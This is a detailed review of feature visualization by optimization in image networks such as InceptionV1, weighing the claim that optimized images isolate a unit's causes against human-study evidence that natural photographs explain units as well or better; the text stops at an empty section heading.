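# Feature visualization by optimization and the claim that it separates a neuron's causes from dataset correlations

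## Two ways to find out what a neuron responds to

Feature visualization is a group of methods for finding out what the parts of an image-recognition network respond to. Such a network contains thousands of small detectors, each of which outputs a number for every image. Training produces these detectors but doesn't label them, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one detects.

One detector in a much-studied network responds strongly to photographs of baseballs. The baseballs are round and white, with curved rows of red stitching, and often have grass or a leather glove around them. The detector could be responding to any of these properties or to some mixture, and because they occur together, baseball photographs alone can't show which. In *Feature Visualization*, Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert (2017) set photographs that excite this detector beside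 a synthetic image that a computer had built from noise to excite it. The synthetic image shows stripes, and the pair is captioned "Baseball—or stripes?" They argue that such an image isolates the cause of the response, but other researchers have since disputed this.

### The network and its units

The network is InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built it for the 2014 ImageNet challenge and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). In the challenge, a program learns from about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then sorts new ones into 1,000 classes. The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through 22 layers of adjustable weights. The combined predictions of seven copies won the challenge, with the right class missing from the top five for only 6.67% of the images.

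Most of those layers are convolutional. A small grid of weights slides across the output of the layer below and computes a weighted sum at each position, and a rectifier then replaces negative sums with zero. The results for one grid at all positions make up a channel. The baseball detector is number 6 of the 512 channels in a middle layer, mixed4a, where each channel applies one detector at 196 places in the image (14 by 14). From here on, "unit" means a channel, and its "activation" is the number it outputs for an image, usually averaged over the positions. The 2017 article often calls a unit a "neuron". The nine main blocks of InceptionV1 have 5,488 units in total, so understanding the whole network requires a method that takes little human labour per unit.

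### Searching a dataset

The obvious method is to run a large set of photographs through the network, record the unit's activation for each, and look at the few with the highest activations. These are the unit's dataset examples. Neuroscientists had earlier studied brain cells in much the same way. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune, describes the experiment in which researchers tried various images on a brain cell, found that edges at a certain angle excited it, and named it an edge detector.

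*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, applied the search to images not used in training. On handwritten digits, it found units whose top images all shared a feature, such as a diagonal straight stroke. But when the same search ranked images by a random mixture of units, the top images had just as much in common. A shared feature among a unit's top images is therefore weak evidence that the unit itself is a natural part of the network to study.

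A major advantage of dataset examples is that they are real photographs, so they show what excites a unit in practice. Researchers can also look beyond the images that excite it most. For example, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) divides the range from zero to a unit's highest recorded activation into ten equal bands and samples images at random from each.

These images are hard to interpret. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) points out that there is no rule for how many images to keep or how to combine them, and that the activation may depend on only part of each image, which is hard to pick out by eye. The baseball is an example of this second problem. The 2019 survey adds that the most informative image may not be in the dataset, because the space of possible images is much larger than any collection of photographs.

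### Building an image instead

Erhan and colleagues drew the conclusion that the search need not stay inside a dataset. A network is a differentiable function of its input, so a computer can work out how to change an image in order to raise a unit's activation. They named the procedure activation maximization. It runs like this:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Pass it through the network and read off the unit's activation.
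3. Compute the gradient of that activation with respect to the pixels, which tells, for each colour value of each pixel, how much the activation would rise if the value rose slightly.
4. Move all the pixels a small step in the direction of the gradient.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds or when the activation hardly rises any more.

This is the machinery that trains a network, turned around. In training the images stay fixed and the weights change, while here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. For a unit *k* whose channel has H × W positions, the goal is the image

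x* = argmaxₓ (1/HW) Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼₖ(x)

where aᵢⱼₖ(x) is the activation of channel *k* at row *i* and column *j* when the input is x. In words, x* is the image with the highest average activation over the channel. The averaging leaves a visible mark. Lucent's *Native Objectives*, a page of documentation for a widely used program of this kind, explains that since the channel applies one detector everywhere, the best image repeats the feature over and over. That is why so many optimized images look like wallpaper. Maximizing a single position should give a single copy.

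The same steps work for a whole class, such as "candle". Olah and colleagues got better images by maximizing the network's raw score for the class than by maximizing its final probability. The probability of "candle" also rises when the scores of the other 999 classes fall, so an image can reach a high probability without containing much of a candle.

In 2009, Erhan and colleagues worked with small networks and small images, either handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or patches of natural photographs of 12 by 12. After every step, they rescaled the image to match the average overall intensity of the dataset. Some limit like this is necessary because a first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, so without a limit, increasing the contrast could raise its activation forever. With the limit, the image that activates a first-layer unit most is a picture of its weights.

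A unit in a higher layer may have no single best image, because its activation is a complicated function that may have many peaks, and gradient ascent climbs whichever is nearest. Erhan and colleagues started from nine different noise images per unit and were surprised that most led to the same pattern. They also tested each pattern on the other units and found that it mainly activated the unit it was made for. But with patches of only 20 by 20 pixels, different starts no longer converged on one image, and InceptionV1 takes images with more than a hundred times as many pixels.

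Researchers have often used the two methods to check each other. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) reported a unit that responded to faces, and supported this with the 48 test images that activated it most and an optimized image. The paper also noted that the top images may reflect noise and that the optimization can get stuck at a local maximum.

### Why the plain procedure produces noise

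The five steps above fail on a modern network if nothing is added to them. The activation climbs very high, and the image fills with high-frequency patterns that mean nothing to a person. Olah and colleagues report that a long run does reveal some of what the unit really detects, but that the noise dominates. Tuning the step size does not fix this.

They did not fully understand the cause, but part of it seems to lie in layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones to shrink the grid. When the gradient passes back through such a layer, it picks up a checkerboard pattern, which then appears in the image.

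The noise also seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. The two are produced in nearly the same way. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, started from a photograph of a ladybug instead of from noise and raised the score for "monarch butterfly" over 30 gradient steps, without changing any pixel value by more than 1% of its range. The picture still looked like a ladybug, but the network classed it as a butterfly. There are evidently many tiny, meaningless changes to the pixels that greatly change an ordinary network's output, and gradient ascent finds them.

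If that diagnosis is right, the plain procedure should produce clean images on a network without such directions. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) tested this on networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Gradient ascent produced recognizable features with no added constraint, and the same features appeared in the test photographs that activated the units most. This is good evidence that the noise comes from how ordinary networks respond to pixels and that gradient ascent only reveals it.

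### Three kinds of remedy

InceptionV1 is an ordinary network, so producing a readable image of its units requires constraining the search. These constraints are called regularization, and Olah and colleagues sort them into three families.

Frequency penalties reduce the noise directly. One can subtract from the score a term for the differences between neighbouring pixels (the total variation), or blur the image a little at every step. Sharp edges are also high-frequency patterns, so the penalty weakens real edges along with the noise. A filter that blurs flat areas but preserves edges helps somewhat.

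Transformation robustness favors images that still excite the unit after small disturbances. Before each gradient step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a random amount. Noise that works only at one exact alignment with the network's grid is no longer effective, whereas a stripe can still excite the unit after moving a few pixels. Even small disturbances help a lot. The article's demonstration shifts the image by a single pixel, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and rescales it by up to a tenth.

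Learned priors constrain the image most. A second network, trained to generate realistic pictures, turns a short list of numbers into an image, and the search adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels. The results look the most like photographs, but it is hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the unit and which from the generator. The generator would draw plausible grass around a baseball whether or not the unit responded to grass.

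Olah and colleagues place all of these on one scale, from the unconstrained search, which produces noisy images, to the dataset search. The dataset search amounts to the strictest constraint, since it allows only images that somebody took. Tightening the constraint makes the images more realistic but brings back the misleading correlations that optimization was meant to remove.

Constraints also lower the activation that optimization reaches. The tutorial for Lucid, the code library that goes with the 2017 article, gives the score for unit 476 of mixed4a after 512 steps: 2,420 with no transformations, 1,853 with shifts of up to 2 pixels, and 1,196 with a strong mix of shifts, rotations and rescalings. These are single runs, each scored under its own transformations, so the exact ratios mean little, but the order is what one would expect if the constraints exclude the patterns that activate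 the unit most. In that sense, a published optimized image is the best image within limits that a researcher chose, partly because the results were legible, and not the unit's true maximum.

### A different route to the same peak

The 2017 article's main technical contribution is a change of coordinates. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light to fine ripples, so it can be described by the strengths of those waves (its Fourier coefficients) instead of by its pixels. In photographs, the broad waves carry most of the energy. Olah and colleagues scaled the waves so that each carries equal energy, so a step of a given size changes the broad waves a lot and the fine ripples only a little. Red, green and blue values also rise and fall together in photographs, so they measured that correlation in the training images and switched to colour axes without it.

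The new coordinates change the direction of steepest ascent, because "steepest" means the most gain per unit of distance and they measure distance differently. They don't change the objective, so every image has the same activation as before and the peaks are in the same places. In Lucid's tutorial, 512 steps on unit 2 of mixed4a reached a score of 809 in pixel coordinates and 1,191 in the new ones. Here the cleaner method also scored higher, unlike with the transformations.

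The new coordinates may do more than speed up the climb. There are many peaks, and the search's route determines which one it reaches. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, a later article on the same techniques, explains this with basins of attraction, the regions from which a search runs to a given peak. New coordinates enlarge some basins and shrink others. Olah and colleagues left the question open. Their searches were still improving after very long runs, which suggests that speed matters. But the new coordinates also reduced the noise when every other remedy was switched off, a sign that they may affect which peak the search reaches as well.

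Most of the article's images come from a recipe that combines these coordinates with transformation robustness and uses no learned prior. It runs Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size to each coordinate, for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step, the program pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, rescales it by up to 5% either way, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding.

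### Beyond InceptionV1

Researchers have since applied the method to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and represent each patch by a long vector. Zhu and Cangelosi treat one coordinate of those vectors, averaged over the patches, as the counterpart of a channel. Their images were more abstract and diffuse than those from convolutional networks, and they found that the optimization became harder as models grew. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also gives optimized images for the inner layers and class outputs of two transformer designs.

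Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) measured the difficulty in *VITAL* while testing their own method, which aims to produce more natural-looking images. They used the 2017 technique to make class images for two large vision transformers, then ran each model on its own images. The models classified 25% and 17% of them correctly. ResNet50, a convolutional network, classified only 21% correctly, so the transformer architecture does not fully explain the low scores.

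Research has also shifted from single units to features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe the first one's activations with only a few active parts at a time. *SALVE* (2025) optimizes images for these features much as others do for units, starting from noise, applying random transformations, and penalizing large pixel values and total variation. For dataset search, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) ranks patches instead of whole photographs, because it found that features in early layers often respond to only a few patches, and sometimes to just one, which makes the whole photograph uninformative.

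## The case that optimization isolates what drives a neuron

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue that optimizing an image is useful even when a dataset already contains photographs that excite a unit, because optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". A photograph contains everything that was in front of the camera, including things that have no effect on the unit. An optimized image begins as noise, and the search changes it only in directions that raise the activation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) make the stronger claim that this "establishes a causal link", because the search added everything in the image to make the unit fire more.

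The difference matters most for images unlike those in the dataset. If stripes drive the baseball unit, it should respond to a striped shirt and hardly at all to a plain white ball. Someone who had seen only the photographs that activate it most would probably predict the opposite. "Feature Visualization" (2017) suggests that dataset methods may therefore be less helpful for predicting how a network behaves on different data.

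### Four units from one layer

The examples are four units in the layer mixed4a. In each case, the photographs that activate the unit most suggest that it detects one thing, and the optimized image suggests another. The photographs suggest baseballs for unit 6, animal faces for unit 240, and clouds for unit 453, while the optimized images suggest stripes, snouts, and fluffiness. In these three cases, the optimized image shows a part or texture of what is in the photographs. For unit 492, the photographs suggest buildings, but the optimized image suggests sky, a separate thing that often appears behind them.

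*Feature Visualization* gives no measurements for the four units, such as how strongly unit 6 activates for stripes on something other than a ball, so the pairs illustrate the argument but don't test it.

### The argument in a toy case

Suppose we describe an image with two numbers between 0 and 1, where *s* is how striped it is and *b* is how much it looks like a ball. A unit's activation is *a* = *s*, so *b* doesn't affect it.

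Suppose also that 100 photographs in the dataset are equally striped and tie for the highest activation, and that 98 of them show balls. A researcher looks at nine of the 100, picked at random. All nine show balls if the two photographs without balls are among the 91 left out, which has a probability of 91/100 × 90/99, or about 0.83. In that case, the researcher concludes that the unit detects balls.

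Gradient ascent doesn't make this mistake. The gradient of *a* is 1 for *s* and 0 for *b*, so the search raises *s* to its limit and leaves *b* where it was in the noise, near zero. The result has stripes and no ball. (A real search moves pixels, so something ball-like could still appear as a by-product of the stripes.)

Looking at more photographs would also help. With 50 of the 100, the chance of seeing only balls falls to about 0.25, and a single striped photograph with no ball and an equally high activation would show that the ball is unnecessary. Optimization has its clearest advantage when all 100 show balls, because then no number of top photographs would reveal the mistake.

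If the formula were instead *a* = *s* + 0.1*b*, the ball would raise the activation slightly. A long enough search would raise both *s* and *b* to 1, and the image would show a complete ball. So when something appears in an optimized image, that is evidence that it raises the activation, but not that it raises it much.

If *a* is instead the larger of *s* and *b*, the unit responds fully to either one. But the gradient is nonzero only for whichever is currently larger, so a search that starts with slightly more stripe than ball adds only stripes. If the final image has no ball, that doesn't show that balls fail to excite the unit.

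"Feature Visualization" (2017) warns that regularization can bring the correlation back, even when *a* = *s*. For example, if a learned prior cannot produce stripes without a ball around them, raising *s* also raises *b*, although *b* has no effect on the unit.

Optimization cannot remove correlations that the network itself has learned. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, gives examples from images optimized for whole classes. Images for some handheld objects contained fingers, hands and arms, and those for "llama" and "zebra" contained zoo-like fences. A fence is not part of a zebra, but it seems to have raised the network's score for that class. Optimization is supposed to separate what affects the network from what doesn't, not an object from its usual surroundings. This is an advantage for anyone looking for such shortcuts in a network.

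### One image shows one facet

Units commonly respond to either of two things. "Feature Visualization" (2017) calls each kind of input a facet of the feature, and warns that even a genuine example can mislead by showing only one. It grants that searching the dataset works better here, because the search can turn up many different photographs at every level of activation, while optimization usually gives one extreme image.

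Other researchers had tried to get variety by clustering the activations from the training set and optimizing towards the centre of each cluster, or by starting the search from different photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found a simpler way, which is to optimize several images at once and reward them for being different. For each image they compute a table called a Gram matrix, with one entry for every pair of channels *k* and *l* in a layer:

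Gₖₗ = Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼₖ aᵢⱼₗ

An entry is large when the two channels are active at the same positions, wherever in the image those are. The table therefore records which textures go together and discards the layout. The idea comes from style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture. The search then maximizes the unit's activation together with a diversity term,

C = −Σₚ Σ_{q≠p} cos(Gₚ, G_q)

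where *p* and *q* run over the images and cos is the cosine similarity of their tables. The more alike the images are, the lower this term.

Unit 143 of mixed4a shows why the diversity term matters. A single optimized image contained eyes and only downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detects fur texture instead. A check against dataset examples broadly supported this second interpretation. One example was a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

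This example supports the method but also weakens the simplest version of the causal argument. The search had produced every part of the first image, yet a reader would still have misnamed the unit from that image alone. The reader would have needed several images and a look at the photographs to correct the mistake.

Because the diversity term pushes images to differ, it can add unrelated artifacts to them, such as eyes. It can also split a unit's facets in unnatural ways. For unit 9 of mixed5a, it showed that the unit responds to several types of ball, but it did not clearly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls.

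Some units have facets with nothing in common. Optimizing for unit 55 of mixed4e produced images of cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues say the unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They argue that no subtle shared property connects these, because the optimized images show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. They call such units polysemantic. The 2017 article had already concluded that single neurons may be the wrong things to study, which is one reason researchers later moved to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features.

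### Curves or clocks?

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) checked the causal claim far more extensively. They studied ten units in mixed3b, the layer before mixed4a, that each seemed to detect curves at a different orientation. They distinguished three claims: that curves cause the units to respond, that the units respond to a wide variety of curves, and that the units have no meaningful second function.

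Optimization produced curves every time, even with a diversity term. For unit 379, the researchers then sampled photographs from the whole range of activations. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the optimized image, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or at a slightly wrong angle. But many of the photographs that activated the unit most were of clocks, and the researchers point out that someone who relied on these could conclude that the unit detects clocks.

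To find which part of a photograph activated the unit, the researchers multiplied the previous layer's activations by the weights connecting them to the unit. They then optimized an image to show the units that had contributed most. This revealed curves, including faint ones that people had overlooked. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations, and the labels matched the activations well. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's expected activation, which weights each activation level by how often it occurs. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire.

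In the most direct test, the team drew curves by computer and varied their orientation and curvature. The best of these drawings activated units by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average dataset image, and they resembled the curves in the optimized images. A bare curve with no clock around it was therefore enough to activate the units. This test is much stronger evidence than a pair of pictures, and nobody had reported an equivalent for the baseball unit. In another test, the team rotated photographs, and as one unit's activation fell, the activation of the unit for the next orientation rose.

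The optimized images also contained unexpected small lines at right angles to the curve. The units respond weakly to these lines. Nobody knows why, but one hypothesis is that many curves in the modern world have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks on the rim of a clock. If that is right, the optimized images partly reflect objects like clocks, because the network learned that curves and these lines go together.

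This work took months, though the team had first expected a week, and it covered ten units out of thousands. Cammarata and colleagues still thought that a glance at a unit's optimized images and dataset examples usually reveals its main function, as it had for the curve detectors. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues likewise call the two together quite a strong argument, because the optimized images show what causes a unit to activate and the dataset examples test whether other kinds of input activate it too.

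### Do the top examples really mislead?

The 2017 argument depends on the premise that the images ranked highest for a neuron are a poor guide to what causes it to activate. Several later studies are relevant to this premise.

Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, compared natural and optimized images for pairs of InceptionV1 units. They treated each pair's activations as a point on a plane and optimized images to push that point as far as possible in each of 60 directions, starting from five different noise images. One pair responded to gratings at opposite orientations. Natural images rarely activated both units at once, and optimized images hardly did either, so the network itself seems to prevent the combination. Other pairs were active together just as rarely in natural images, but optimized images could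 activate both units without this difficulty.

The researchers also show two pairs of neurons whose activations are uncorrelated across ImageNet photographs. In the first pair, raising either neuron's activation forced the other's down, while in the second, both could be high with little trade-off. Photographs alone would have made the two pairs look alike. These are a few chosen pairs, but they show on the original network that correlations in a dataset can differ from constraints in the network.

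The problem also occurs with text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found that a neuron in the language model BERT can seem to represent one simple concept when it actually represents something far more complex. This happens partly because common text datasets cover only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. The examples that activate a neuron most strongly in one dataset can therefore suggest a simple concept only because of what that dataset happens to contain.

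In vision transformers, a feature can be most active at a patch that isn't driving it, because these networks mix information from across the whole image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe an SAE feature they labelled "despair". In one image it was most active on a patch of background floor, but spilled pills elsewhere were driving it. To test such cases, they inserted patches one at a time into a blank image. The activation recovered faster when they ordered the patches by estimated influence on the feature than when they ordered them by the activation at each patch. They inspected the first 100 features of each layer by eye and judged that this kind of mismatch was rare in early layers but affected about 14% of features at layer 22. They call this judgement subjective.

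Two studies from 2026 tested whether intervening on a feature explains it better than ranking images does. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model an empty image, activated one SAE feature inside the model, and asked it to describe the image. These descriptions complemented those based on top-activating images, and a method that combined the two gave the best explanations.

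Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, also changed features inside the network but turned the result back into a picture. They begin with a real photograph and multiply one SAE feature's activation by a factor γ, which shifts the network's internal description of each affected patch from *h* to

h′ = h + (γ − 1) z w

where *z* is the feature's original activation and *w* is its direction in the network. A separately trained decoder then draws an image from the altered description. These reconstructions are edited photographs and not optimized images: no search climbs towards a maximum, and the decoder supplies the realism. The study therefore tests the premise about top examples, and the general idea that interventions help, without testing the 2017 remedy.

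Judging by its top photographs, one of the researchers' features seemed to represent pale tail feathers in birds, but it could also have represented the tail's pose or whether the bird was flying. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the tail turned whiter, which supported the colour interpretation.

To measure this, they showed an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, evidence about a feature and two new photographs, and asked it to pick the photograph with the higher activation. The photographs in each pair were very similar overall but differed strongly in the feature's activation. The test covered 1,000 features, with five pairs each, for every combination of four datasets and two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Guessing would score 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, and for ImageNet.

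| Evidence | NABirds, DINOv3 | NABirds, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 66.3 | 61.0 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| Top examples and reconstructions | 68.2 | 63.8 | 71.4 | 72.3 |
| Top and low-activation examples | 73.0 | 67.9 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| All three | 74.8 | 69.2 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

Scores with top examples alone were well above chance in every case but far from perfect, especially on the birds, where many properties occur together. Adding reconstructions raised the score in seven of the eight combinations, but only by 0.5 to 2.8 points. With 5,000 pairs, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, so the smallest gain may be due to chance.

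Adding ordinary photographs with low activation helped more than adding reconstructions in all eight. The toy case suggests why. If the dataset contains a photograph of a ball without stripes, and its activation is near zero, that photograph rules out the ball as directly as an optimized image does. Top examples are therefore weak partly because they leave out images with low activation, and adding natural images can fix that part of the problem without optimization.

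The exception was DINOv3 on ImageNet, where reconstructions lowered the score from 74.7% to 71.4%. Gu and colleagues note that ImageNet's categories are coarser, which makes the better photograph easier to identify without help. That would explain a small gain but hardly a loss. The reconstructions may also have often been wrong. When the researchers fed edited images back into the network, the altered feature moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

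## The case that natural images tell people as much or more

Gu and colleagues showed an AI model two photographs and asked which one activated a feature more. Since 2020, researchers have given people much the same task, to find out whether optimized or natural images explain a unit better. If an optimized image isolates what drives a unit, someone who has studied the image should be good at predicting the unit's activation.

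Three studies, all co-authored by Roland Zimmermann and Wieland Brendel, directly compared natural images with feature visualizations. In two of them, people predicted activations better from natural images. In the other, which came closer to testing knowledge of causes, people did equally well with both.

### Picking the photograph that excites a unit more

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) is the earliest of the three. In a standard trial, each participant saw 18 reference images for one unit of InceptionV1, nine that activate it strongly and nine that activate it least. Between the two sets were two new photographs, the query images, one that activates the unit near the top of its range and one near the bottom. The participant picked the photograph they expected to activate the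 unit more, rated their confidence, and then learned the answer. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

The query images were always ImageNet photographs. The references were either other ImageNet photographs or images the team had optimized with the 2017 recipe, for both high and low activation. The team chose extreme queries to find out how much the references could help at best.

Experiment I covered 45 units and had ten participants who knew convolutional networks. Experiment II covered 80 units, had ten experts and 13 lay people, and varied the number of references. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues later repeated the comparison online with 260 crowdworkers and nine units, as a check for *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with margins of two standard errors.

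| Test | References per unit | Optimized | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment I | nine high, nine low | 82 ± 4 | 92 ± 2 |
| Experiment II | nine high, nine low | 72 ± 4 | 91 ± 3 |
| Experiment II | one high | 64 ± 5 | 73 ± 4 |
| Online repeat | as in Experiment I | 65 ± 3 | 84 ± 3 |

Natural images helped people more than optimized images in every arrangement. Optimized images still helped, since people without reference images scored close to chance in Experiment I. In that experiment, people were also more confident with natural images and answered about 3.7 seconds faster on the trials they got right.

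Experts and lay people did about equally well in Experiment II, and both did better with natural images, so inexperience doesn't explain the gap. An unlucky choice of units doesn't explain it either. Experiment I included nine units hand-picked for being easy to interpret, most of them from the appendix of the 2017 article. Participants scored slightly higher on these units with both kinds of reference, but they still did better with natural images.

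Increasing the number of reference images from one to 18 raised the score by 18 points with natural images and by 8 with optimized ones. Three participants said the low-activation images were important to their decisions, which fits what Gu and colleagues later found with an AI judge.

Natural images did not have the advantage for every unit. In Experiment I, four of the ten participants answered correctly for one unit with optimized references and nine with natural ones, while for another unit these numbers were reversed. Ten answers per unit are too few to say much about either unit, but Borowski and colleagues suspect that such units are hard when their reference images look too different from one another.

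### Does the test favour photographs?

One objection is that natural references and natural queries come from the same dataset, so people can match them by general appearance. They also activate the units about equally strongly, whereas the optimized images activated them roughly ten times as strongly. Borowski and colleagues tried to remove the difference in activation by stopping the optimization once the image activated the unit as strongly as a natural image. The resulting images had little colour contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features.

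The experiments address the objection that people mainly want explanations of how units behave on natural inputs. Supporters say optimized images show more precisely what a unit responds to. If so, the extra precision should help people predict how the unit responds to photographs, but it did not in these experiments.

This is a good answer to anyone who recommends optimized images as a guide to strongly activating photographs, but a weaker answer to the 2017 claim about causes. In the toy case from the previous section, only stripes matter, but 98 of the 100 top photographs show balls. Suppose each trial pairs one of those 100 with a photograph that has neither stripes nor a ball. Someone who wrongly believes that the unit detects balls will pick correctly in 98 trials and can guess in the other two, for an expected score of 99%. Someone who knows that stripes are the cause will score 100%,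 so the mistake that optimization is supposed to prevent lowers the expected score by only one percentage point.

The same research group later acknowledged this problem in the appendix to a 2023 study described below. Its example was a unit sensitive to feathers, whose top photographs would probably show whole birds. To test whether people know what causes a unit to respond, researchers have to change something in the image.

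### Hiding part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch of 90 by 90 pixels covered in a single flat colour. One copy had the patch where it reduced the activation most, and the other had it where it left the activation highest. People had to pick the copy with the higher activation, which should be easier for someone who knows which part of the picture drives the unit.

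The study covered 18 units of InceptionV1 and had 250 crowdworkers in its main analysis, 50 for each of five conditions:

- **Optimized:** nine images made with the 2017 method.
- **Natural:** nine of the photographs that activate the unit most.
- **Mixed:** five natural and four optimized images.
- **Blurred:** natural photographs, blurred except for the patch that matters most to the unit.
- **None:** no references at all.

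The paper's two first authors also took the test under every condition. These are the percentages of correct answers, again with margins of two standard errors:

| References | Crowdworkers | Two authors |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 67 ± 4 | 69 ± 5 |
| Natural | 67 ± 3 | 73 ± 3 |
| Mixed | 67 ± 3 | 68 ± 4 |
| Blurred | 66 ± 3 | 70 ± 4 |
| None | 60 ± 3 | 62 ± 3 |

Crowdworkers did significantly better with every kind of reference image than with none, but no kind was significantly better than another. Natural images no longer had the advantage they had in the earlier task. Mixing natural and optimized images, which is close to how researchers use them in practice, worked no better than using either kind alone. The two authors scored somewhat higher with natural images, but the margins of error overlap, and the authors had designed the task and saw the same photographs several times.

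Simple rules that ignore the unit did almost as well as people with references. Choosing the copy in which the patch hid less of the main object scored 63%, as did choosing the one in which it covered the more uniform area. This helps explain how people without references could score 60%.

People who saw optimized images also agreed with one another less. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.33 for pairs of crowdworkers who saw natural references, 0.14 for pairs who saw optimized ones, and 0.28 for pairs who saw no references. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues suggest that people are more used to natural images and so draw more consistent information from them.

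The tie between optimized and natural images is weak evidence that they are equally useful. Combining the two margins of error gives a difference of 0 plus or minus about 5 points, while the benefit of having references was only about 7 points. One kind could be more than 50% more useful than the other, and a study of this size could easily fail to detect it.

Each patch also covers about 16% of the image and has a fixed shape, which the researchers acknowledge limits how precisely it can cover the part that matters. A patch could separate buildings from the sky behind them, one of the 2017 examples, but it could hardly separate a baseball's stitching from its roundness, because hiding one largely hides the other. So the test is better suited to features in different parts of a photograph than to features of the same object, and three of the four 2017 examples involve features of the same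 object.

### Newer optimized images

Both studies used the 2017 method, so their results may not apply to images optimized with better methods. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACO, a method for large networks, on which the 2017 method often produces unreadable images. MACO represents an image as a sum of waves. It fixes each wave's strength at its average in natural photographs and optimizes only the phases, which determine how the waves line up.

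A test of MACO used a version of the patch task on whole-class units in three networks and analysed the answers of 174 people. Compared with having no references, MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2 when a mask faded out the unimportant areas and by about 2.5 without the mask. Images made with the 2017 method multiplied the odds by about 1.3, but this was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. Optimized images can therefore support this kind of prediction better than the 2021 results suggest. But the study didn't include natural images as references, so it can't show whether MACO images would help people more than photographs.

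Scores on this task also depend on where the patches go. In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed the patches as the 2021 study had. People without any references scored 83%, because one of the two patches often covered only background. For the main study, Fel and colleagues moved that patch onto another object or another part of the same object.

Görgün and colleagues had 58 people rate their VITAL images, which scored well above MACO's. For units inside the network, participants rated how closely each optimized image matched the natural image crops that activate the unit most. This treats the natural images as the standard of correctness, so if a unit's top photographs were misleading, an optimized image that revealed this would get a low rating.

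VITAL also depends on photographs. It adjusts an image until the activations in earlier layers are distributed as they are for the photographs that most activate the unit, rather than maximizing the unit itself. It weights those activations by their estimated relevance to the unit, to keep out things that occur alongside the cause, such as grass around an animal. How well it separates causes from correlations therefore depends on how good those estimates are.

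### Nine networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, returned to the original task of picking one of two photographs and found that neither larger networks nor larger training sets make units easier to understand. They tested 767 units in nine networks, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million weights to a newer design with 89 million. They collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 crowdworkers, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks.

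The researchers left out optimized images for the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make them. People did better with natural images in all seven other networks, scoring around 80%, so the earlier result was not specific to InceptionV1.

One of the seven networks was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Such training reduces the noise in optimized images, so this network's optimized images should have been the most helpful. People scored significantly higher with them than with those of the ordinary ResNet-50. Natural images were still far more helpful, so adversarial noise can explain at most part of why optimized images do worse.

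For almost all the networks, people shown natural reference images were also right more often when they felt sure of an answer than when they didn't. With optimized images, this was true for two networks at most, so people mostly couldn't tell when they had understood a unit.

For each unit, the team looked for the strongest diversity term at which the optimized images still activated the unit at least as much as the best photographs did. This avoided settings that favoured one network over another. But the diversity term can add unrelated artifacts, according to the 2017 article, so using as much of it as possible may have put the optimized images at a disadvantage by making them harder to read.

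### Less extreme photographs

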